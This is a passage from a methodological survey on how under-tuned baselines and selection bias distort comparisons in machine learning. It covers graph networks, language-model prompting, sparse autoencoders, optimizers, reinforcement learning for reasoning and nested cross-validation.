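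Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) studied the same question for node classification in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, and *Can Classic GNNs Be Strong Baselines for Graph-level Tasks?* (2025) returned to whole graphs. Some newer papers have adopted tuned baselines as a result. *Fully Inductive Node Representation Learning via Graph View Transformation* (2025) follows the 2024 study in its evaluation and credits that study with showing that ordinary graph networks are strong after an extensive hyperparameter search. The paper tests 45 combinations of width, depth and learning rate for each baseline on each dataset, with five runs per combination.

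*Unifying and Enhancing Graph Transformers via a Hierarchical Mask Framework* (2025) uses the tuned code from Luo and colleagues for three classic networks and lists one shared search space for all models. That space has 135 combinations. Models with attention also choose among four numbers of attention heads, which would make 540 if the search covers every combination. Newer methods can therefore get a larger search even when the shared ranges are identical.

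Graph transformers may still have an advantage on some kinds of data. *OpenGT* (2025), a benchmark of these models, reports that many of them perform about as well as ordinary graph networks when linked nodes tend to have the same label, but most do significantly better when linked nodes often have different labels. The benchmark leaves out the graph networks designed for the latter case, so the transformers' lead there is only over general-purpose baselines, not the strongest available competitors.

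## Tuned comparisons of language models

Comparisons of language models depend on choices that researchers make once and rarely revisit. The wording and format of a prompt can suit one model better than another. Researchers who study a model's internal activity have to choose a layer and a way of reading it. Those who compare training methods have to choose the learning rate and similar settings, which they often copy from an earlier paper.

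### One prompt for every model

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), an established framework, typically gives every model the same prompt. The prompts are deliberately simple, to encourage the development of models that don't need "model-specific incantations".

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, ran six models on seven HELM benchmarks with five kinds of prompt. The first is HELM's own, which doesn't call for any reasoning. The second puts HELM's instruction into the template of DSPy, a framework for building and optimizing prompts. The third adds an instruction to reason step by step. The fourth and fifth add a search to this step-by-step prompt. The fourth tries 16 random sets of up to three worked examples, and the fifth uses 13 trials to choose both the examples and a new instruction written by a language model.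 Neither search uses the test questions.

Each pair below gives a model's accuracy in percent, first with HELM's prompt and then with the kind of prompt that worked best for that model. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult reasoning questions, and MedCalc-Bench tests calculations from patient notes.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | MedCalc-Bench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 77.1 → 78.4 | 34.0 → 34.7 | 70.9 → 73.2 |
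| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 → 80.6 | 21.0 → 35.3 | 64.8 → 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1 → 75.4 | 15.8 → 26.3 | 61.4 → 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 62.2 → 71.1 | 18.8 → 27.0 | 61.0 → 65.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.7 → 68.5 | 11.3 → 22.5 | 57.2 → 64.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.9 → 68.6 | 4.7 → 22.7 | 47.8 → 60.4 |

Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini led Claude by 13 points with HELM's prompt but trailed it by 0.6 with the best prompts. Qwen3 4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, a model about 18 times its size, on both benchmarks in the table. The order of the models' average scores stayed the same under all five kinds of prompt, though HELM's prompt nearly doubled the gap between the top two.

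Some of the changes on single benchmarks are too small to trust. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini's lead of 0.8 points became a deficit of 2.2, but each score has a 95% interval of about three points either way. Picking the best prompt by test score also raises every model's score a little. This increase doesn't explain the two reversals between Claude and o3 Mini, because Claude also leads on both benchmarks when every model gets the plain step-by-step prompt.

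Changing the default prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning accounts for almost all of the gain. Averaged over models and benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the DSPy template, 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3% with the searches. The searches also added more than 1,700 tokens to the prompts, while the step-by-step prompt added 164. The only reasoning model of the six, o3 Mini, gained least, probably because it reasons before answering whatever the prompt. HELM's prompt had therefore given it an advantage over the other models, as raw tables did for CatBoost.

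A prompt search can also lower a model's score when it has few validation questions. On MMLU-Pro, the search over instructions and examples had only 35, and Llama scored 56.5% with the resulting prompt, eight points below its score with HELM's prompt. With the plain step-by-step prompt, it scored 68.5%.

Aali and colleagues themselves make one comparison in which they tune only one of the models. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, they raised Qwen3 4B's score from 65.4% to 78.8% and compared this with public leaderboard scores such as GPT-4o's 81.7%. The larger models might also have improved with tuned prompts. *DSPy* (2023), the paper that introduced the software, recommends comparing models under a stated program and optimization strategy. This makes a comparison reproducible, though the result may not hold for another strategy.

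### The winner's curse in prompt tuning

Researchers who try K prompts on the same questions and report the highest score run into the selection bias described earlier. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call it the winner's curse. They argue that the reported number should instead estimate how well the whole procedure, tuning a prompt and then using it, would do on new questions. Their correction, SIREN, works as follows:

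1. Finish the prompt search on one set of questions and freeze a shortlist of K prompts.
2. Split a separate set of questions in half at random. Score every prompt on the first half and turn the scores s₁ to s_K into weights, wₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ).
3. Score the prompts on the second half and take the average with those weights.
4. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.

To compute the confidence interval, SIREN randomly reweights the questions many times. The calculation accounts for how a question can affect the result through both the held-out scores and the weights.

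Zhang and colleagues tested this with 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. They used two search methods and four budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, for a total of 176 comparisons between a tuned and a default prompt. The table shows how often each way of reporting led to the same conclusion as a reference calculation, out of 44 comparisons per row. The numbers in brackets are average differences from the reference score, in percentage points.

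| Subject and search | Highest score on all questions | Choose on one half, test on the other, ten splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | 21 (+3.06) | 29 (+2.25) | 42 (−0.01) |
| Mathematics, DSPy | 33 (+1.43) | 39 (+0.67) | 43 (−0.05) |
| Law, random search | 15 (+1.90) | 27 (+1.17) | 42 (+0.08) |
| Law, DSPy | 40 (+1.01) | 40 (+0.08) | 40 (−0.20) |

Reporting the highest score gave a different verdict from the reference in 67 of the 176 comparisons, or 38%. SIREN did so in nine.

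These counts exaggerate the problem for anyone who uses the best prompt, because the reference is SIREN's own weighted average, computed over 100,000 splits. With τ = 1 and scores between 0 and 1, the weights are almost equal. For example, two prompts with accuracies of 30% and 40% get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. SIREN therefore comes close to measuring the average performance of the shortlisted prompts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences for the other methods partly reflect this choice of rule.

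The middle column scores each winning prompt on held-out questions. In every row, the highest score on all the questions is 0.7 to 0.9 points above this held-out score. That gap is a rough estimate of how much the highest score overstates the performance someone would get from using the best prompt. Even this estimate may be slightly too high, because choosing a prompt on only half of the questions leads to slightly worse choices.

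A bias of that size can still reverse a close verdict. With DSPy and the largest budget, one Mistral model scored 16.9% on mathematics with the default prompt and 17.6% with the best tuned prompt. On held-out questions, the tuned choice averaged 16.7%, so the apparent gain disappeared. Another of the disagreements is harmless because it comes from a tie, which Zhang and colleagues count as a wrong verdict. With the smallest budget, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with both the default prompt and the best tuned prompt.

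### Sparse autoencoders and tuned probes

Inside a language model, each layer represents every token (a word or part of one) as a vector of numbers, its activations. A sparse autoencoder turns this vector x into a much longer one,

z = σ(xW + b),

where σ sets small values to zero. Training adjusts W and b, along with a second matrix that converts z back, so that the reconstruction stays close to x while few entries of z are active. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, stands for one recognizable concept. If it does, a classifier might learn more easily from z than from x.

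Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse-autoencoder probes with tuned baselines on 113 two-class datasets, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. The probes were classifiers that used the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose averages differed most between the classes. The baselines used the activations directly, with five kinds of classifier and ten configurations of each. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and probes together. Adding the probes slightly lowered the average test score, and it did not help when training examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced.

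An earlier report had found a small advantage for sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that its baseline combined the tokens of a text badly, and they showed how much this choice can matter:

| Sparse-autoencoder probe reads | Baseline reads | Sparse autoencoder wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value of each feature over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
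| Either of these, chosen by validation | Last token or a learned average over tokens | 8.7% |

The learned average weights each token's score xₜ·v in proportion to exp(xₜ·q), with q and v learned from the data. Improving the readout on only one side of the comparison made sparse autoencoders look about nine times as successful, but more than half of that increase disappeared when the readout was improved on both sides.

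The comparison wasn't perfectly even. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and they tried only one kind of classifier for the sparse-autoencoder probes. But they chose which autoencoders to use partly by average test score, which favours the autoencoders. They accept that further work on the autoencoder probes might put those probes ahead, but ask that the baselines get the same effort.

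Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared sparse autoencoders with other methods on two tasks. Detection means recognizing whether a passage expresses a concept, and the table gives AUROC. Steering means changing the activations while the model writes, so that the concept appears in its answer. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the ratings,

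3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives zero. The averages cover two layers in each of two Gemma models.

| Method | Detection, 9B model, layer 20 | Detection, 9B model, layer 31 | Detection, average | Steering, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.098 |
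| ReFT-r1 (trained for both tasks) | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts with logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by description | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The standard way to use a sparse autoencoder here is to take the feature whose machine-written description names the concept. Choosing the feature by its score on labelled training passages raises detection from 0.695 to 0.917. Most of the autoencoder's apparent weakness at detection therefore came from poor feature selection, although even with better selection it only matches word counts. The ranking also depends on the layer, as ReFT-r1 comes first at layer 20 of the larger model but falls behind word counts at layer 31.

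Selecting features that were better at detecting a concept did not improve steering, and the steering score went from 0.165 to 0.157. A feature that responds to a concept doesn't necessarily make the model produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that sparse autoencoders are good for steering if researchers select the right features. In *Steering LLMs?*, a reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used Arad and colleagues' output score, which is meant to indicate how well a feature steers. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions by topic, and looked for features that were active in posts with a particular tag. They then dropped features with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches.

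On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that had averaged 0.615 in AxBench. They still did worse than prompting. Most of the improvement remained without the output score. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions, so clearer labels can't fully explain the improvement.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result is strong evidence that some features steer much better than AxBench's average suggests. It is weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders match LoRA, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts and nobody reran LoRA on the new ones. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best matches, which makes their test narrower than AxBench's. A user who wants to steer towards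 a particular concept may find no good feature for it.

### Optimizers and an under-tuned AdamW

AdamW, a version of Adam, has long been the standard optimizer for training language models. Many papers claim that a replacement makes training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that a common AdamW baseline was badly tuned. Several papers had copied its settings from the GPT-3 recipe. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made training with AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a speedup as was claimed for several of its rivals.

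Wen and colleagues then tuned 11 optimizers on models with 130 to 520 million parameters. They changed one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the validation loss, and repeated this until nothing improved. Such a search can miss interactions between settings, but it treats all the optimizers alike. To measure speed, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss as a function of the number of training tokens D,

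L(D) = αD^(−B) + β,

and used it to find how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens and the other optimizer needs 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Measured, up to 520 million parameters | Measured, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
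| Mars | 2 | under 1.2 | not tested |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | under 1.2 | not tested |
| Sophia | 2 | not significant | not tested |

The figures for Mars and Cautious AdamW are the average for optimizers that, like AdamW, scale each weight's update separately. Muon and Soap multiply whole matrices of gradients, and this group consistently led on the smaller models. Soap's original claim was the closest to the new measurement, and its inventors had run a separate hyperparameter search for the baseline.

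Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. Kron, another matrix method, needed its high value to beat AdamW, so fixing weight decay at the conventional 0.1 would have hidden its advantage. In one experiment, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value removed its lead over Mars.

The paper introducing the Sophia optimizer tuned the learning rate of its AdamW baseline, but its code didn't fully shuffle the training data. The incomplete shuffling lowered AdamW's best learning rate, so the tuned value was too low for properly shuffled data.

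The remaining gains may matter little at larger sizes. The speed-ups are measured in tokens rather than time, and each step of a matrix method can take up to 10% longer even with efficient code, which could cancel most of a 1.1-fold gain. At 1.2 billion parameters, models trained with Muon averaged 67.0% on a set of standard tasks, against 67.2% for AdamW. A fitted curve predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion parameters, but this extrapolates from 16 much smaller runs. The developers of Kimi K2, a very large model, chose a variant of Muon.

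In another 2025 benchmark, Semenov and colleagues also tuned their optimizers and ranked Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between the two groups' rankings to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, and Mars is designed to reduce that noise. Each ranking could be right for the hardware that group had.

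### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

By early 2025 many papers reported that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, had greatly improved mathematical reasoning. The baseline in these papers is usually the same model before the extra training. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, report that Chandak and colleagues checked seven such papers and found that the scores given for the original models were well below those reported elsewhere. Stoltz and colleagues suggest that prompt wording, length limits and errors in extracting the answer could have caused the difference.

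Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested many of the new models. They tuned the sampling settings for each model, used its proper prompt format and allowed long answers. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, moved some scores by up to 15 points. Changing the hardware moved one model's score by up to eight points.

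The table compares a 1.5-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill, with versions that received further reinforcement learning. AIME is a mathematics competition, and the 2024 test has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. For AIME, the table reports the average score over ten runs and the standard deviation between runs. MATH500 has 500 questions, and each model was run on it three times.

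| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (baseline) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The reported gains for the Open-RS models were 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust gains across the benchmarks.

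That verdict may be a little harsh on some of the others. The standard deviations describe single runs, and an average of ten runs is about a third as uncertain. Random variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain all of STILL-3's six-point lead on AIME 2024. The lead could still depend on those particular 30 questions, and on the 2025 test it shrinks to 1.7 points, while FastCuRL keeps a lead of 4.7 points.

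The gains were much larger when researchers applied reinforcement learning to a base model, one not yet trained to follow instructions. On MATH500, the method Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4%. But Qwen's developers had also released an instruction-tuned version, which scored 82.9%, and Oat-Zero was 3.5 points behind this stronger baseline. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such results as evidence that instruction tuning remains superior, with one exception among the models they tested. But in their table, Oat-Zero leads the instruction-tuned model by 28.0% to 15.7% on AIME 2024 and by 43.8% to 41.3% on OlympiadBench, another collection of competition problems, and trails it by less than two points on three other tests.

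## Surveys of how often published baselines are too weak

Researchers usually repeat a comparison because they suspect something is wrong with it, so a list of failed repeats can't show how common weak baselines are. Estimating that requires reading many papers and counting those whose baseline could have been stronger. This is hard to judge without rerunning every experiment, but researchers can apply written rules for a fair comparison or look for a better score already published for the same method.

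### Sixty of 76 papers on fluid equations

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, applied written rules to papers on partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as a fluid's velocity change over space and time. Engineers solve these equations with standard numerical methods, typically on a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many papers train a neural network to approximate the solution and report how much faster the network is than a standard solver.

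McGreivy and Hakim require such a comparison to follow two rules. The network and the solver must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the solver must use an efficient method for that equation. It is easy to break the first rule when researchers run a slow, accurate solver to produce training data, train a less accurate network on the data, and then compare the two speeds. The solver would also run faster on a coarser grid, but the researchers chose the grid to produce training data and never adjusted it for the comparison.

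The search covered papers available by April 2023. It found 82 that compared speeds in this way, and 76 of them claimed to beat the standard method. Of those 76, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 passed and two were doubtful. At least 41 broke the rule on equal accuracy, 25 used an inefficient method as the baseline, and some did both.

McGreivy and Hakim also reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. Four of the ten show the range of outcomes:

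| Paper and equation | Published advantage of the network | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fluid flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Bar-Sinai and colleagues, Burgers' equation | 4–8 times coarser grid | 2–4 times fewer unknowns |
| Lu and colleagues, advection | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Wang and colleagues, Burgers' equation | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |

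Applying the rules takes judgement, but McGreivy and Hakim passed a paper when they were unsure. They also wrote to every paper's authors and received 15 replies about 23 papers. Six of the replies disagreed with them, and they changed six entries because of the correspondence. If 12 more of the 60 weak-baseline verdicts were wrong, 63% of the papers would still have weak baselines.

A bigger limitation is that the 79% covers only papers that claimed a win, and a weak baseline makes a win more likely. Suppose half of all studies use a weak baseline, and the network wins in 90% of those studies but only 25% of the rest. Then 78% of the wins would come from studies with weak baselines, although only half of all studies used one.

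Losing results do seem to go unreported. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 papers with 60 on physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be slower than standard solvers on this kind of problem. Relative speed or computing requirements are mentioned in 80% of the abstracts in the first group and 8% in the second. Readers of a claimed speed-up in this field had good reason to expect a weak baseline, but weak baselines could be a good deal less common among all the comparisons that researchers ran.

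### The living leaderboard for graph learning

Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, automated the count using language models that screen titles and abstracts, find the results tables and copy the scores into a database. On 15 October 2026, the database held 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers.

Ritzert checked whether each score was significantly worse than one that another paper had already published for the same method on the same dataset. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one score was outdated in this sense. Of the individual results that could be compared, 16.8% were outdated at publication. Including better scores from later papers raises the share to 24.8%.

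To measure how much an outdated score matters, let p be the score in the paper, c the better score published elsewhere for the same method, and s the best score of any method on that dataset. The better score closes a share

|p − c| / |p − s|

of the gap to the best. If a paper gives a baseline 70%, another paper gives it 76% and the record is 80%, the share is 0.6. It was at least one half in 38.5% of cases. This figure ranged from 26.2% on citation networks to 75.0% on the Long Range Graph Benchmark, where Tönshoff and colleagues had already shown that the original baselines were badly tuned.

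The significance test depends on what the two papers report. If both give a standard deviation, Ritzert uses Welch's t-test,

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m is a mean score, s its standard deviation and n the number of runs. The difference counts if it is significant at the 5% level. Where the number of runs is unknown, Ritzert assumes four, which is usually cautious. For example, two scores of 70 and 73 with standard deviations of 2 do not differ significantly with four runs each (t = 2.1, below the critical value of 2.4), but they do with ten (t = 3.4).

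If only one paper gives a standard deviation, Ritzert treats the other paper's score as exact and checks whether it lies outside the first score's 95% confidence interval. If neither paper gives one, Ritzert counts any difference as significant, even 0.1 points. About one in five recent papers gives no standard deviations, so some of the scores counted as outdated may be too low by only a trivial amount.

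### Luck, names and protocols

Comparing a score with the best of many earlier ones favors lucky scores, the same selection bias that affects the best of many configurations. Suppose 21 papers run the same method equally well and their scores differ only by chance. For a given paper, each of the others has a 2.5% chance of being significantly better, but the chance that at least one of the 20 is significantly better is about 21%, assuming normally distributed errors of known size. That is more than the 16.8% that Ritzert found. Many results have far fewer than 20 predecessors, so luck probably doesn't explain all of them, but it could explain a fair number for popular baselines. Ritzert doesn't correct for multiple comparisons. A simple correction would be to divide the 5% threshold by the number of earlier scores.

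Counting papers with at least one outdated result makes the problem look larger than counting individual results. If each comparable result had an independent 16.8% chance of being outdated, a paper with only six comparable results would have a 67% chance of containing an outdated one. The papers in the database average 31 results, though not all of those have an earlier score to compare with. The rate for individual results is therefore more informative.

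Large gaps are less likely to be due to luck, but a large share of a gap can still be a small number of points. If a baseline is reported at 80.0%, the record is 80.4%, and a lucky run of the same baseline elsewhere reached 80.2%, that run closes half of the gap with a gain of only 0.2 points.

Methods with the same name can also differ. The program treats "GCN", "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)" as one method, the graph convolutional network. An influential benchmark, for example, had added extra layers to its ordinary graph networks. In *Position*, Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) removed these layers and some related changes. GCN's score on the Amazon-ratings dataset then fell from 48.7 to 44.3, and GraphSAGE's from 53.6 to 43.4. They kept the old hyperparameters, which may not have suited the plainer networks, so poor tuning could explain part of the drop.

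Amazon-ratings is also one of Ritzert's worst cases, with baseline scores that are much too low in 45% of its tables. Some of those tables may report the plain network, which is a weak baseline if a better version is known, but not necessarily an under-tuned one.

Evaluation protocols differ as well. Ritzert filters out results with a different metric and obvious outliers, but acknowledges that incompatible scores can still be compared. Outdated scores are less common on the Open Graph Benchmark, which Ritzert attributes to its public leaderboard, where researchers can look up the best result. The benchmark also standardizes evaluation, which would reduce the gaps even without better tuning.

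Other errors make the count too low. In a manual check of ten papers, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the program had found only 63.9% of the results it should have extracted, so some better scores are missing from the database. The best published score may also come from a poor search, so a baseline can match it and still be under-tuned.

### Falling scores on ENZYMES

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues plotted the accuracies that papers reported over 12 years on ENZYMES, a collection of 600 protein graphs in six classes. An older method without neural networks reached about 52%, and early graph networks often exceeded 60%. Some papers from 2023 and 2024 report less than 30% for similar networks.

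Older papers typically used ten-fold cross-validation with the same class proportions in each fold, while newer ones often use repeated random splits with 10% of the graphs for testing, which gives noisier scores. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues think this change explains part of the variation but not the sharp fall, and they blame poor settings for much of the rest. For example, one 2024 paper trained for only 100 passes through the data, which they consider too few for such a small dataset.

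Noise is unlikely to explain the low scores, as Bechler-Speicher and colleagues argue. With 60 test graphs and a true accuracy of 60%, the score on a single split has a standard deviation of about six points, so an average over several splits would almost never be 30 points too low. Lenient reporting doesn't fully account for the higher old scores either, because GIN reached 59.6% under the strict protocol of Errica and colleagues. Poor settings are the most likely cause of the low scores, but Bechler-Speicher and colleagues didn't test this by rerunning the recent experiments with longer training. Their plot also covers only a handful of selected papers, so it can't show how common such low scores are.

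Each of these papers treats all its methods the same way, so its ranking might still be correct. But the ranking might also favour methods that learn quickly, because stopping training early hurts them less.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues reran a baseline on PCQM4Mv2, a large molecular dataset. Since 2021, papers had quoted an error of 0.1195 for GINE, an ordinary graph network, while graph transformers usually had errors of about 0.09 or less. With new settings, GINE's error fell to 0.0913, closing 78% of its gap to the best transformer in the comparison (0.0832). The new GINE also has six times as many parameters, about as many as some of the transformers, so the old score reflected an outdated size as well as outdated tuning.

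### Copied scores in relational learning

Relational learning makes predictions, such as whether a customer will stop buying, from a database of linked tables. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (Hayler, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) examined nine methods with published results on RelBench, a relational learning benchmark. Six had settings tuned for each task, but only three came with a description of how. Two newer graph methods, RelGNN and RelGT, were tuned and then compared with untuned scores from an older baseline, GraphSAGE. Copying scores from earlier papers is common in this field, and Hayler and colleagues say they have done it themselves.

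Comparisons with copied scores can be unfair for reasons other than tuning. Five of the nine methods appear to have used data recorded after the benchmark's cut-off date. This affects only the motor racing database, one of seven in the benchmark, but applying the cut-off there lowers one model's AUROC by more than ten points. On another task, correcting a data leak lowered scores by two to six points, so older results look too good. In a later version of the benchmark, a gradient boosting baseline scored no better than chance because the code gave it only missing values at test time.

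Hayler and colleagues reran several methods under one protocol. The table gives Elo ratings, which summarise wins and losses over 21 tasks. A lead of 400 points means about a 91% chance of winning on a given task.

| Method | Rating from published scores | Rating after rerun |
|---|---|---|
| RelGNN | 1949 | 1503 |
| RelGT | 1806 | 1605 |
| GraphSAGE | 1691 | 1714 |

The order reverses mainly because the new methods fell, not because the baseline was better tuned. Tuning improved on GraphSAGE's default settings in 14 of the 21 tasks, but GraphSAGE gained only 23 points, well within the uncertainty. RelGNN may have been under-tuned in the rerun, since it got ten trials while its published settings imply a grid of more than 25,000 combinations. Hayler and colleagues also had to rewrite its training code because the original was not public. They disclose a conflict of interest, because their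 company's own model came first among those with standardized tuning.

### From frequency to cause

In *FairPrep*, Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) inspected the code of a study by Friedler and colleagues that compared ways of making classifiers treat groups of people more equally. The code tuned these fairness interventions on the test data but left the baseline classifiers at their default settings.

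To see what missing tuning could change, Schelter and colleagues ran 1,344 experiments on the records of 1,000 people with known credit risk. In many cases, tuning the classifiers raised accuracy and made the fairness scores vary less from one random split to the next. Schelter and colleagues suggest that missing tuning may be why Friedler and colleagues had found that such scores vary a lot. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Schelter and colleagues could not reproduce the original results directly. If so, the missing tuning affected a conclusion about stability rather than a ranking, and a survey that looks only for low baseline scores could easily miss it.

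*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) sorts the criticisms in 107 papers on evaluation, covering images, language, recommender systems, reinforcement learning and other areas. It describes unequal tuning budgets and mismatched network designs as a common failure. People tend to write such critiques where they already suspect problems, so the review shows that these faults occur in many fields but not how often.

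One of the review's examples shows how to separate the effect of an algorithm from the effect of other changes in its code. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm PPO had appeared much better than its predecessor, TRPO, but its code also contained refinements such as rescaled rewards. Researchers ran both algorithms with and without the refinements. PPO did better when both had them and when neither did, but adding the refinements helped more than changing the algorithm. The review also notes that researchers have reused some popular test sets for a decade, against textbook advice, with little or no over-fitting, so the frequency of a practice does not by itself show that it does harm.

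Weak baselines are clearly common in the two fields where someone has counted them, even if luck and selection inflate the percentages. No one knows how many are weak because of poor tuning. The usual fault in the fluid papers was comparing methods at unequal accuracy, and the low scores in graph learning reflect a mix of poor settings, chance, different protocols and different versions of a method. Rerunning the experiments behind a random sample of the outdated graph scores, under one protocol and with both the published settings and newly searched ones, would show roughly what share is due to tuning.

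## How to tune a whole pipeline without using the test data

A joint search over features and classifier can fit chance patterns in the data it uses for scoring. To keep those patterns out of the final result, researchers can treat the feature step, the classifier and the search as one procedure and test it on data that no part of it has used.

### The procedure

The data split comes before anyone computes or chooses anything, and it should keep near-duplicates together. In *D2ML*, Nigam, Amara and colleagues (2026) predicted how strongly molecules block enzymes involved in lung cancer. They grouped molecules that shared a core structure or had very similar fingerprints, and assigned whole groups to training, validation or testing.

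The next step is to write down one search space for both stages. Some settings exist only if the search has picked a certain option, as in this example for molecules:

```
fingerprint: ECFP or RDKit
    if ECFP:  radius from 1 to 4
    if RDKit: largest piece from 5 to 9 bonds
    values:   bits or counts
    length:   1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 columns
classifier: random forest or logistic regression
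    if random forest:       smallest group it may split, from 2 to 10
    if logistic regression: C from 0.001 to 1,000
```

Without the conditions, a search would waste trials varying the ECFP radius while using the RDKit fingerprint. Yogatama and Smith also used conditions for text, where the longest n-gram can't be shorter than the shortest one. Nigam and colleagues searched two fingerprint radii and two fingerprint lengths together with the settings of each neural network. They gave their linear baseline the same fingerprint options and the same number of trials, 40.

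The search then runs inside two loops. The following version of nested cross-validation extends the code of Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, to include the feature step:

```
split the data into 5 outer folds
for each outer fold:
    test = this fold
    rest = the other 4 folds
    split rest into 5 inner folds
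    for each configuration that the search tries:
        for each inner fold:
            fit the features on the other 4 inner folds
            fit the classifier on those features
            score the pipeline on this inner fold
        average the 5 scores
    best = the configuration with the highest average
    refit the features and classifier on rest, using best
    score once on test
report the 5 test scores and their mean
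```

With 12 configurations, this takes 5 × (12 × 5 + 1) = 305 training runs. Errica and colleagues' protocol takes less compute because it replaces the inner folds with a single validation set, but that makes the choice of configuration noisier.

As in that protocol, the mean score measures the method and the search together. To get a model for later use, one runs the inner search again on all the data and keeps the resulting model.

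### What leaks without the outer folds

A common shortcut is to tune once on the full dataset, often in a preliminary study, and then cross-validate with the chosen settings. The settings then depend on data from every test fold. Cawley and Talbot measured the effect on 13 datasets with a classifier that has only two settings. The error rate looked lower with the shortcut than with separate tuning in each fold on all 13 datasets, and significantly lower on 11. On a thyroid dataset, it was 3.7% with the shortcut and 4.3% without it. The same problem occurs if a researcher picks a fingerprint radius using the full dataset and then calls it fixed.

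Another shortcut is to tune on the first five train-test splits and use the median settings for all 100. Cawley and Talbot found that this lowered the apparent error of one classifier on heart disease data by 1.0 point and that of another by only 0.3. Across the 13 datasets, the first classifier looked significantly better than two properly tuned rivals when it was tuned with the shortcut, but the three were about equal when all were properly tuned. The bias remained in a simulation where no test examples were used for tuning. The median of five searches varies less than the result of a single search, so the shortcut understates how much error a bad search can add.

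### Features that need refitting in every fold

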